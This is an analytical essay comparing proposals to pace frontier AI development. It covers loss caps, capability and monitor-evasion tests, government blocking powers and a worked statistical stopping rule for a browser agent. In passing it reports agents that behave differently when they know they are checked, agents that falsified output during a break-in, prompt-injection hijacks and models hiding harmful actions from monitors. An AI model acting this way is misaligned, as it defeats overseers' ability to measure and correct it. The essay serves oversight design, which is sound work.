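机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) summarises Pachocki's reasons for choosing this measure. One number covers a wide range of abilities, and it doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as a benchmark does. It might also help developers anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test, and they can measure it before reinforcement learning, which has risks of its own. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.70, but he expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well by then.

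Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the one-paragraph proposal in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning.

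Pachocki's proposal includes a measure and an action. It also ties the restart to progress in safety, which few of the companies' own pauses did in advance. But he left the limit for developers to agree on, and his range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of when new abilities will arrive. The milestone for restarting is also loose, because developers could meet it with a successor to today's monitors that works badly.

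There may be little time to agree on a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the losses OpenAI published, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761. At the faster rate, a released model would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 in about six. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would take nearly three years. OpenAI's internal model already has a loss of 0.732.

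However, the faster rate comes from less than a year of data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small.

### Why one number won't fit two companies

A common limit on loss also requires measuring every model's loss on the same scale. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.50, and the second model looks much closer to the limit.

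The companies also test on different text, because each uses its own code. Anthropic's figures run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for its strongest internal model in November 2026. A limit of 0.70, applied literally to both companies, would have ruled out every Claude model but allowed OpenAI to continue.

Both problems look fixable. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters removes the effect of the tokens. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. According to Davidmanheim, defenders of the proposal replied that the adjustment was easy and that nobody had yet made a specific proposal. He answered that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave it to others to explain why its rule needs adjusting to be fair. Each company could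 also set a limit on its own scale, but then somebody would have to decide whether the limits were equally strict.

### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, published the company's figures on 4 December along with a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

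His strongest objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards, in reinforcement learning. Several models with almost the same loss have very different scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The losses below are comparable only within one company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
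| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 is the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Mowshowitz found the same thing in OpenAI's chart, where the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

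In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best models' scores (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held at the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would, particularly once a cap had made later training the main way to improve a model.

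Halving the speed would still be a large effect. Pachocki had himself listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of the measure, and he also wrote of "other measurements". Kaplan's figures rule out a cap on loss alone, but not the use of loss as one limit among several.

Kaplan also objects that developers could game the measure. They could change how training winds down, or train for a goal other than predicting the next token, to report a worse loss without making the finished product worse. Customers don't choose products by their pretraining loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this, whereas to get a worse capability score they would have to sell a worse product or lie.

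Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming, in which a very capable model never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite. Subtler tricks would also work. If a model with a true loss of 0.732 gave the right token a one-in-a-million chance at 1% of positions, its loss would rise to about 0.86, close to GPT-4.5's. An auditor who read the training code might catch this, but Larsen and colleagues warn that it could be unclear what counts as gaming when a company has other reasons to change its training method.

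The most consequential objection is that a cap would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase the score. He cites as evidence automated alignment tests of four Claude models that went through later training in the same batch. Measured misbehaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

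Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The models compared also differ in how strong they were after pretraining, whereas the concern is about adding more reinforcement learning to a weak pretrained model. A more direct test would be to train two models to the same capability score, one mostly through pretraining and the other mostly through reinforcement learning, and compare how they behave.

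Pachocki's side also has evidence. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve at the same time. The two scientists therefore disagree about which stage of training makes a model harder to control, and neither has published an experiment that settles the question.

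### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He would add a capability score taken after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that research people still direct. Embedded evaluators would check the results on models that outsiders can't otherwise access.

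This set of measures is better because it covers the finished model and one of the ways it might escape control. However, it is further from being a rule, because each measure needs its own threshold and developers would have to decide what to do when two measures conflict. METR's estimate for automated AI research was 1.97 against Anthropic's threshold of 2, which suggests that people would argue over this measure just when a decision depended on it.

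Computing power may be easier to audit, and the laws in California and New York cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But according to 机器之心, Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 below that cutoff, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding the cutoff in any single training run.

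### Whether a cap would hold, and when it could end

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project analysed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think it would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing down.

Larsen and colleagues' main additional worry is what they call overhang. Researchers would keep finding better training methods under the cap without using them at full scale. If the cap ended, a company broke it, or a rival stole the methods, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend. Lifland had discounted Anthropic's six-week delay for much the same reason. They would therefore limit research into better pretraining methods as well. Larsen and colleagues also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman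 AI researcher.

They support the proposal anyway, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, and they note that Pachocki doesn't name one. They argue that a gap in a first standard is easier to fix than having no standard at all.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or will find out soon. If he is right, an honest judge could not lift the limit, and companies with a great deal of money at stake would press for an easier milestone. That is a reason to define the milestone before the limit takes effect, while no company yet knows how far it will fall short.

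### Altman and Brockman's limits

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, developers would pass each limit only after showing their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

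"How far AI may exceed people" is easier to understand than a loss of 0.70 but much harder to measure. Models already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, yet METR's staff rejected every evaluation that models designed for them. A usable limit would therefore have to specify the tasks, the people whose performance counts and the permitted margin, and Altman and Brockman give no number. They suggest using Pachocki's perplexity, but no point on that scale corresponds to human ability. The Rupture Brief adds that they name no outside verifier or government overseer. They cite OpenAI's September pause, which came "at a real competitive cost", as a precedent, but it shows only that the company was willing to stop then, not when it would stop again.

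### Amodei's principles for legislation

Amodei published his proposal on the same day, and it is the only one of these that would give the decision to a government. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what a law would contain:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
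- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a commercial release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to every frontier company's safety practices.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
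- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block a release would give the decision to an outside judge, which nearly every company policy lacks. "Unacceptable" is no more precise here than it was in OpenAI's statement of March 2025, but the vagueness matters less when whoever interprets the word doesn't profit from the release. Amodei also wants a well-defined administrative process, so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions.

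Embedded evaluators would give the deciding body evidence that a company might otherwise withhold, such as results from an unreleased model or the true date a pause began. The evaluators wouldn't make any decisions themselves. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps for the whole industry.

The speed limit is the most definite of the five. It could take the form of a waiting period in which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company's own wait could grow over time. An evaluator could check compliance with either period from dates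 alone. But a waiting period ends on schedule whatever anyone finds during it, so it is a stopping condition only if someone can extend it after a bad result.

Amodei doesn't want the law to replace existing liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that compliance shouldn't protect a company that fails to take reasonable care, and agrees with him. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. Lawsuits can give companies a financial reason to be careful, but they are usually filed after the harm has occurred.

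None of this is law yet. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed.

### A two-month time horizon

Another proposal is to halt development when METR's time horizon reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. It includes a measure, a threshold, an action and an outside judge, but no condition for resuming work.

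The limit also needs a definition of "two months". At 40 working hours a week, two months is about 350 hours. A time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach that length around the end of 2027. Counting every hour of the day instead would move the date to the summer of 2028. If the measurements were off by a factor of 2.3, which is plausible according to one reanalysis of METR's data, either date would shift by about four months in either direction.

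The judge would need tasks that take a skilled person two months, and enough of them to estimate a 50% success rate. Having people do even 50 such tasks once each would take more than eight years of labour, so the judge would probably have to rely on estimates of how long the tasks take.

The threshold may also come too late. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet. That period ends in September 2027, about three months before the trend reaches 350 hours.

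| Proposal | Measure | Threshold | Action | Judge | Restart condition | Public in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Pretraining loss and others | Not set | Do not cross the limit | None named | Monitoring milestone, undefined | Outline only |
| Kaplan | Capability, evasion of monitors, AI's share of research, loss | None reported | Slow down, details open | Developers, with embedded evaluators checking | None reported | Outline only |
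| Altman and Brockman | How far AI exceeds people | Not set | Do not pass the limit | None named | Adequate safeguards, undefined | Outline only |
| Amodei, power to block | Risk found in official tests | "Unacceptable" | Block release, training or internal use | Government | None reported | Outline only |
| Amodei, speed limit | Days since training ended | 60 to 90 days | No use in research on stronger models | Government, by implication | The period ends | Yes, if enacted |
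| Two-month horizon | METR's time horizon | Two months | Halt | Independent body | None in the basic version | Yes |

### How far the limits would reach agents

The weak email agent with access to two million accounts could use a model whose loss is far above any limit and whose time horizon is far below two months. The company could double the number of accounts without approaching either threshold. Limits on training restrict only one way of expanding the agent, which is to give it a stronger model. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) argues similarly that perplexity can't show "what an agent will do when handed an API key", the credential that lets software use an online service. O'Shei would test how models handle tasks and permission limits in isolated environments.

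The blocking power Amodei proposes is broader because it covers commercial releases, so a regulator could use it to keep a new agent off the market. But the tests he describes are for biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks, so an agent that sometimes forwards password resets to criminals might pass. Giving an approved agent more permissions might also not count as releasing a new model. For the power to apply, a law would have to treat a large expansion of permissions as a release.

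Limits on training could still help the argument for early release. Robert Trager's condition for iterative deployment was that each system should differ only slightly from the last, so that lessons carry over. A cap that prevents large jumps would help meet that condition, but it would have to cover the finished model. A cap on loss alone would have missed the jump from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1, which gained 15.5 points on Anthropic's index with no change in loss.

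A cap might also lead companies that can't compete by offering stronger models to compete by letting existing agents do more with less supervision. There is no evidence on this yet, but Kaplan predicts the same kind of displacement within training, where a limit on one stage moves effort to another.

The speed limit is the proposal closest to a rule about agents, although Amodei designed it for a different purpose. It bars a new model from research on stronger models for a fixed number of days while allowing other uses. It therefore restricts what an agent may do and for whom, and a regulator could write a similar rule for customers, such as one barring a new agent from acting without approval in its first 60 days on sale.

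## A worked stopping condition for an agent release

A rule that responds to an agent's failures is harder to write than a fixed waiting period, because someone has to decide how many failures are too many, who counts them and what happens next. Medical researchers, conservation agencies and makers of self-driving cars have had to write such rules, and agent developers could borrow much from them.

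### How clinical trials stop early

A clinical trial exposes people to a treatment to find out whether it works, so its organisers are in much the same position as a developer running a pilot. They look at the results during the trial and may end it early if the treatment is clearly working, has little chance of working or is hurting people. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) recommends planning these interim looks before the trial begins. An outside committee, usually called a data and safety monitoring board, then reviews the results.

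Planning matters because every extra look is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Researchers conventionally accept a difference between two treatments as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, but that 5% assumes a single look. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, showed that someone who looks five times and stops at the first result that passes has a 14% chance of declaring a winner between two equally good treatments. With ten looks, the chance is 19%.

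Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial in which neither treatment was better. When each group had 143 patients, 45 had done well in one and 29 in the other, a difference that would have been significant at the 5% level. By the end of the trial, the groups were much larger, and the same gap of 16 patients was far from significant.

Statisticians correct for repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each one. For five looks, Pocock's method requires a result each time that chance would produce less than about 1.6% of the time. The O'Brien-Fleming method is very strict at the early looks, when results swing widely, and relaxes to about 4% at the fifth. The *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* has only one early look, with a threshold of 0.31% at the halfway point and 4.97% at the end.

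These methods prevent the mistake a developer makes when it checks its agent's failure rate every week and widens access after the first good week. Software companies face the same problem in A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports that O'Brien-Fleming limits keep the false alarm rate close to the intended 5% in those tests too.

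A developer shouldn't apply the strict early standard to every decision, though. In trials, it mainly guards against concluding too soon that a treatment works. The protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* allows the monitoring committee to stop the trial for harm on less evidence than it would need to stop for benefit. The similar claim for an agent is that it is safe enough for more people. A developer should therefore apply the strict standard to early expansion and require less evidence to pause.

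Trials are an imperfect model even in medicine. Of the 38 cancer trials whose organisers answered Pocock's question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Decades later, Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues found in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* (2016) that protocols still often left stopping guidelines vague or omitted them. Monitoring boards also usually only advise. In the candidiasis trial, for instance, the trial's own steering group makes the final decision. Ciolino and colleagues think boards should treat numerical limits as guidelines, because a board may know something relevant that the numbers don't include.

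Some harms also can't be specified in advance. Researchers testing the Alzheimer's drug atabecestat planned to enrol 1,650 people but ended the trial after 557 had joined, because some showed signs of serious liver trouble. They stopped the drug immediately and monitored the participants for another six months. A stopping rule for an agent likewise needs a provision for a single alarming event, and somebody has to keep looking for damage after the halt.

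### Rules for technologies, rivers and vehicles

Unlike participants in a clinical trial, someone who receives a misdirected email from another person's agent has not agreed to take part in an experiment. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that introducing any technology with little track record amounts to an experiment on society. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change.

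Early release is one answer to that dilemma, and van de Poel accepts gradual introduction as a way to learn, but he attaches sixteen conditions. The experimenters should first have exhausted other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. They must be able and willing to stop the experiment, and they must settle who is responsible for stopping it. They must also scale up deliberately and avoid locking society in to the technology. The people affected should have some influence over the experiment, be able to withdraw from it, and receive compensation for irreversible harm.

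Van de Poel doesn't require every affected person's consent, since that would give each of them a veto, but he does want approval from a democratically legitimate body. US law requires no such approval before a company launches an agent. Bystanders also have difficulty withdrawing, because they can't stop other people's agents from emailing them. Van de Poel offers his conditions as a framework for argument, not a checklist. They help a developer decide what a rule should cover, but they contain no numbers for setting its threshold.

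American agencies that manage rivers and public land have had to choose thresholds. Under adaptive management, an agency adjusts its plans as monitoring results come in, much as developers do under iterative deployment. Critics complained that this flexibility let agencies do as they liked, so some agencies added triggers. *Decision Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011) defines a trigger as a "pre-negotiated" commitment to take a particular action if monitoring shows a particular result. The paper compares triggers to traffic lights, where yellow means slowing down or repairing damage and red marks a legal limit that nobody may cross.

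The plan to protect salmon in the Columbia River shows how triggers can go wrong. Federal agencies set an early warning at a four-year average of returning fish so low that it had less than a 20% chance of occurring, and a stronger trigger at a level with less than a 10% chance. The state of Oregon objected that the triggers would fire long after the decline had become dangerous, and would then lead to plans and studies when the fish needed action. In 2011 a federal judge rejected the wider plan because it relied on measures that were not reasonably certain to happen, writing that an agency could not "simply promise to figure it all out in the future".

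At the Pinedale gas field in Wyoming, a 15% fall in mule deer numbers required the government to choose a remedy from a list. A conservation group complained that the gas companies had designed the list and that it let them decide whether to change their operations.

Self-driving cars are a closer match for agents, since both are software that acts in situations its makers can't fully foresee. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is safe, and to attach safety performance indicators to its claims. Koopman and Kane (2021) insist in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* that a measurement without a threshold is not an indicator. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the attached claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument.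 Anthropic's published attack rates would not qualify as indicators because they had no threshold.

The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as a sensor repeatedly missing pedestrians, and does not let developers rely on lagging indicators alone. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists responses that range from lower speeds and smaller operating areas to grounding the whole fleet. But UL, which publishes the standard, leaves the acceptable level of risk for others to set.

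| Practice | What an agent rule can use | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Limits set in advance, an outside board, strict evidence for early expansion | A treatment that stays the same, and participants who have consented |
| Van de Poel's conditions | Deliberate scaling, named responsibility for stopping, compensation | No thresholds to copy |
| Adaptive management | Graded triggers, each tied to an action | Changes slow enough to count once a year |
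| UL 4600 | Leading and lagging indicators tied to safety claims | Failures as hard to overlook as a car crash |

People also try to make agents fail. An attacker who knows how a developer tests for prompt injection can look for whatever the tests omit, whereas studying a drug's trial protocol doesn't make the drug more dangerous.

### An illustrative rule for a browser agent

The following rule is an illustration, with numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic possible. A real developer would have to justify its own numbers.

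A session is one task a user gives the agent. A serious unauthorised action is one the user neither requested nor approved, and that costs somebody more than $500, exposes private information or can't be undone within a day. A severe event injures someone, harms more than 1,000 people, causes over $1 million in losses or involves breaking into another organisation's systems.

| Part | Illustrative rule |
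|---|---|
| Measure | Confirmed serious unauthorised actions per million sessions |
| Threshold | 6 or more in a block of a million sessions, against a tolerated rate of 2, or any single severe event |
| Action | Within 24 hours, a freeze on new users, permissions and connected systems, and on stronger models. After a severe event, the agent must also ask for approval before every action |
| Judge | An outside body with access to the logs, which decides what counts |
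| Restart condition | The repaired agent passes reruns of the failures and new variants of them, then has 3 or fewer serious actions in the next million sessions |
| Publication | The rule before launch, and the count after every block |

The gap between the tolerated rate of 2 and the trigger of 6 allows for luck. If failures happen independently at an average of λ per million sessions, the chance of seeing exactly k of them in a block follows the Poisson distribution:

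e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Adding up these chances shows how often a trigger would fire.

| True rate per million sessions | Chance of 4 or more | Chance of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 57% | 21% |
| 8 | 96% | 81% |

A trigger of 4 would freeze a tolerable agent about once in every seven blocks. A trigger of 6 would rarely do so, and it catches an agent four times worse than tolerated 81% of the time in the first block and 96% of the time within two. An agent only twice as bad as tolerated would probably get through any one block, but it has only about a 5% chance of getting through twelve.

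Pocock's warning about repeated looks applies here in a milder form. The judge can check the count every hour within a block without causing extra false alarms, because the count never goes down. But each new block is another chance for a false alarm, and over twelve blocks that chance grows from 1.7% to 18%. Raising the trigger to 7 would reduce it to about 5%, but would also reduce the chance of catching a rate of 8 in a single block to 69%. The lower trigger seems better, because a missed problem hurts people, while an unnecessary freeze delays growth for a few weeks.

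Failures caused by attackers won't be independent, because one malicious web page might hijack six sessions in an afternoon. If failures always came in groups of six, an agent with an average rate of 2 would set off the trigger in 28% of blocks. Those would be false alarms judged by the long-run average, but most people would want a developer to stop adding users while somebody was hijacking the agent.

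The rule freezes expansion rather than switching the agent off, partly because an abrupt stop can itself do damage. Perez points out that pressing an escalator's stop button unnecessarily can injure the riders, and an agent halted halfway through a task might have paid for a flight without booking the hotel. A freeze also lets existing users keep producing the evidence that the judge needs for the restart. An agent back at the tolerated rate would pass the test of 3 or fewer 86% of the time, and one whose rate was still 8 would pass 4% of the time. If the count reached 6 again during the freeze, the agent should lose the freedom to act without approval.

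Perez also describes a precedent for reopening in stages. After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the company trained a classifier to block the technique that had prompted the order, and access returned step by step within three weeks.

A block of a million sessions suits a release to about 20,000 people. If each person gives the agent two tasks a day, a block lasts 25 days. With a million such users, there would be 60 million sessions a month. The tolerated rate would then correspond to 120 serious actions, and a trigger at about 145 would have roughly the same false alarm rate as before. That trigger is 2.4 serious actions per million sessions instead of 6, so the test would detect much smaller increases above the tolerated rate.

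But an agent working as well as promised would seriously harm 120 people a month, compared with about two in the smaller release. A rate that seems acceptable for a pilot may not be for a mass product. The judge should therefore set a new tolerated rate before each large expansion, and the developer should have to explain why the benefit justifies that many failures.

### What a clean record can and cannot show

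Suppose that the agent has no serious failures at all. If its true failure rate per session is p, the chance of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, which is very close to

3 ÷ n

After 10,000 clean sessions, a developer can rule out only failure rates above 300 per million, which is 150 times the tolerated rate. A pilot with 1,000 users would produce 10,000 sessions in five days, so a clean first week provides almost no evidence about rare failures. The same pilot would need about two years to collect the 1.5 million clean sessions required to rule out rates above the tolerated 2 per million.

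Small pilots are good at finding common failures, and Anthropic's pilot found many attacks worth defending against. But small pilots can't show that an agent is safe enough for millions of people. To get evidence of very low failure rates, a developer has to let many people use the agent. That supports expanding access gradually, but also stopping at each stage long enough to count the failures.

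UL 4600 requires developers to tie each measurement to the version of the product that produced it, and the same should hold for agents. When a developer replaces the agent's model, the count of clean sessions should return to zero, however high it was.

Some of the old evidence may still be usable. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes replaying recorded sessions to see where a changed agent would depart from the old one. If a new model takes the same actions on the recorded inputs, the old outcomes still apply to those sessions. Where it acts differently, the developer needs new runs or has to assume the worst.

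Zhao and colleagues tested the approach on safety gates, which check an agent's actions before it takes them. A log of 7,200 sessions wasn't enough to decide whether to adopt either of two gates that let the agent try again after a refusal, because the log didn't show what the agent would do next. When they reran only the blocked sessions from saved states, they reached the same decisions as a live test while making half as many calls to the agent. A developer can do this only if it has saved those states and recorded when each harm occurred. Without the timing, it can't tell whether a gate would have prevented the harm.

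These calculations assume that monitors catch every failure. If they catch only half, an agent with a true rate of 8 failures per block produces an average of 4 confirmed failures, and the chance that the trigger fires falls from 81% to 21%. Lowering the trigger to 4 keeps false alarms at about 2% but raises the chance of detection only to 57%, so no choice of threshold can fully make up for the missing data.

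An agent may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is checking. In their sandbox, Zhao and colleagues found that telling the agent about a gate made their predictions of its behaviour wrong. So it's better to count failures in ordinary use than in tests, and the judge shouldn't reveal which sessions it plans to audit. These measures still wouldn't help much against a model that can hide what it has done, and agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified some of their output.

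A failure count is thus least reliable for the most capable models, and it gives no warning of a failure that has never happened. The rule needs a capability trigger as well, which would act as a leading indicator. As an illustration, either of these findings by outside testers would set it off:

- A new model's time horizon is at least twice that of the model that earned the agent's current permissions.
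- The developer's monitors miss more than 10% of the harmful actions that testers have instructed the model to hide.

The new model would then start with 20,000 users and ask for approval before every action until it had completed a block without reaching the failure trigger. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, these restrictions would apply about three times a year, for at least 25 days each time. This would disadvantage a developer whose rivals don't do the same, though it could keep selling the older model to everyone else in the meantime.

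Neither trigger can replace the other. The weak email agent with two million accounts would never set off the capability trigger, but an attack on it would set off the failure trigger within hours.

### Under-reporting, gaming and unreachable thresholds

The developer holds the logs and, under this rule, loses money when the count rises, so it could report fewer failures than it finds or look less hard for them. Embedded evaluators would make concealment harder, but the judge also needs sources that the developer doesn't control, such as banks, website operators and the people harmed. Hugging Face, for example, detected and stopped the July break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

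Comparing reports from two independent sources also gives an estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose that in one month the developer's monitors find 30 failures, outsiders report 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The monitors found half of the failures that outsiders reported, so they probably found about half of all failures. That puts the total near 60, of which both sources missed about 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate will be too low if both sources tend to notice the same conspicuous failures, so the judge should also plant some harmless failures and see how many the monitors catch.

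Under a fixed trigger, a developer that improves its monitoring finds more failures and is more likely to face a freeze, so it has a reason to leave the monitoring as it is. If the judge measures detection and lowers the trigger for a developer that catches only half of the failures, poor monitoring no longer brings an advantage. A report that the developer hasn't resolved within 14 days could count as confirmed, so that the developer doesn't gain by delaying.

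A developer could game the rule without hiding anything. It might split each task into ten sessions, which would cut the failure rate tenfold without making the agent safer. It might ask users for such broad permission at the start that hardly any action counted as unauthorised. Or it might release a minor update whenever the count reached 5, and claim that the count should restart from zero for the new version.

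The judge can prevent the first two by settling the definitions of a session and of approval before launch. After an update, clean sessions from the old version should no longer count, but its failures should still count until the new version has completed its own block. The judge would also need to decide which updates are large enough to count as a new version, perhaps with the help of replayed sessions. Otherwise, a product that changed every week would never finish a block.

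Nobody will foresee every trick, so the rule should include a way to check whether its indicators work. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring them, for example by looking for accidents that happened when no earlier indicator had crossed its threshold. If an agent caused a severe event in a month when its failure count and test results had looked normal, the judge would have to change the measures before allowing a restart, even if the developer had already repaired the agent.

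The three cases in *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012), the journal version of Nie and Schultz's study, also involved arguments over who designs, runs, interprets and pays for monitoring. Agent developers could avoid some of these arguments by paying the judge's fees into a fund before launch, so they couldn't withhold the money after an unwelcome count.

A company might also accept the arrangement but choose a threshold it never expects to reach. Publishing a table of how often agents with different failure rates would reach the threshold makes this easier to expose. If the threshold were 20, for example, anyone could calculate that an agent failing at four times the tolerated rate would almost never reach it.

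A milder trigger below the main one would also help. *Guidelines for planning genomic assessment and monitoring of locally adaptive variation*, written for conservation biologists, recommends placing trigger points throughout an indicator's range so that managers act before a crisis. In the agent rule, 4 serious actions in a block could require the developer to publish an explanation and the judge to audit the count. A tolerable agent would reach that level about once in seven blocks and would have only a 2.5% chance of going 24 blocks without reaching it. Such a long run without a trigger would therefore mean either that the agent was much safer than the rule required, in which case the judge could lower the tolerated rate, or that someone had stopped counting properly.

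A fixed rule may sometimes force a pointless freeze. Clinical trials handle this by letting the monitoring board override the stopping rule, which works because its members gain nothing if the trial continues. The judge of an agent release could have the same discretion. It could impose a freeze before the count reached 6 if something looked wrong, but it would have to publish its reasons for lifting one early. The developer could argue its case to the judge like anyone else, but expansion would stay frozen in the meantime.
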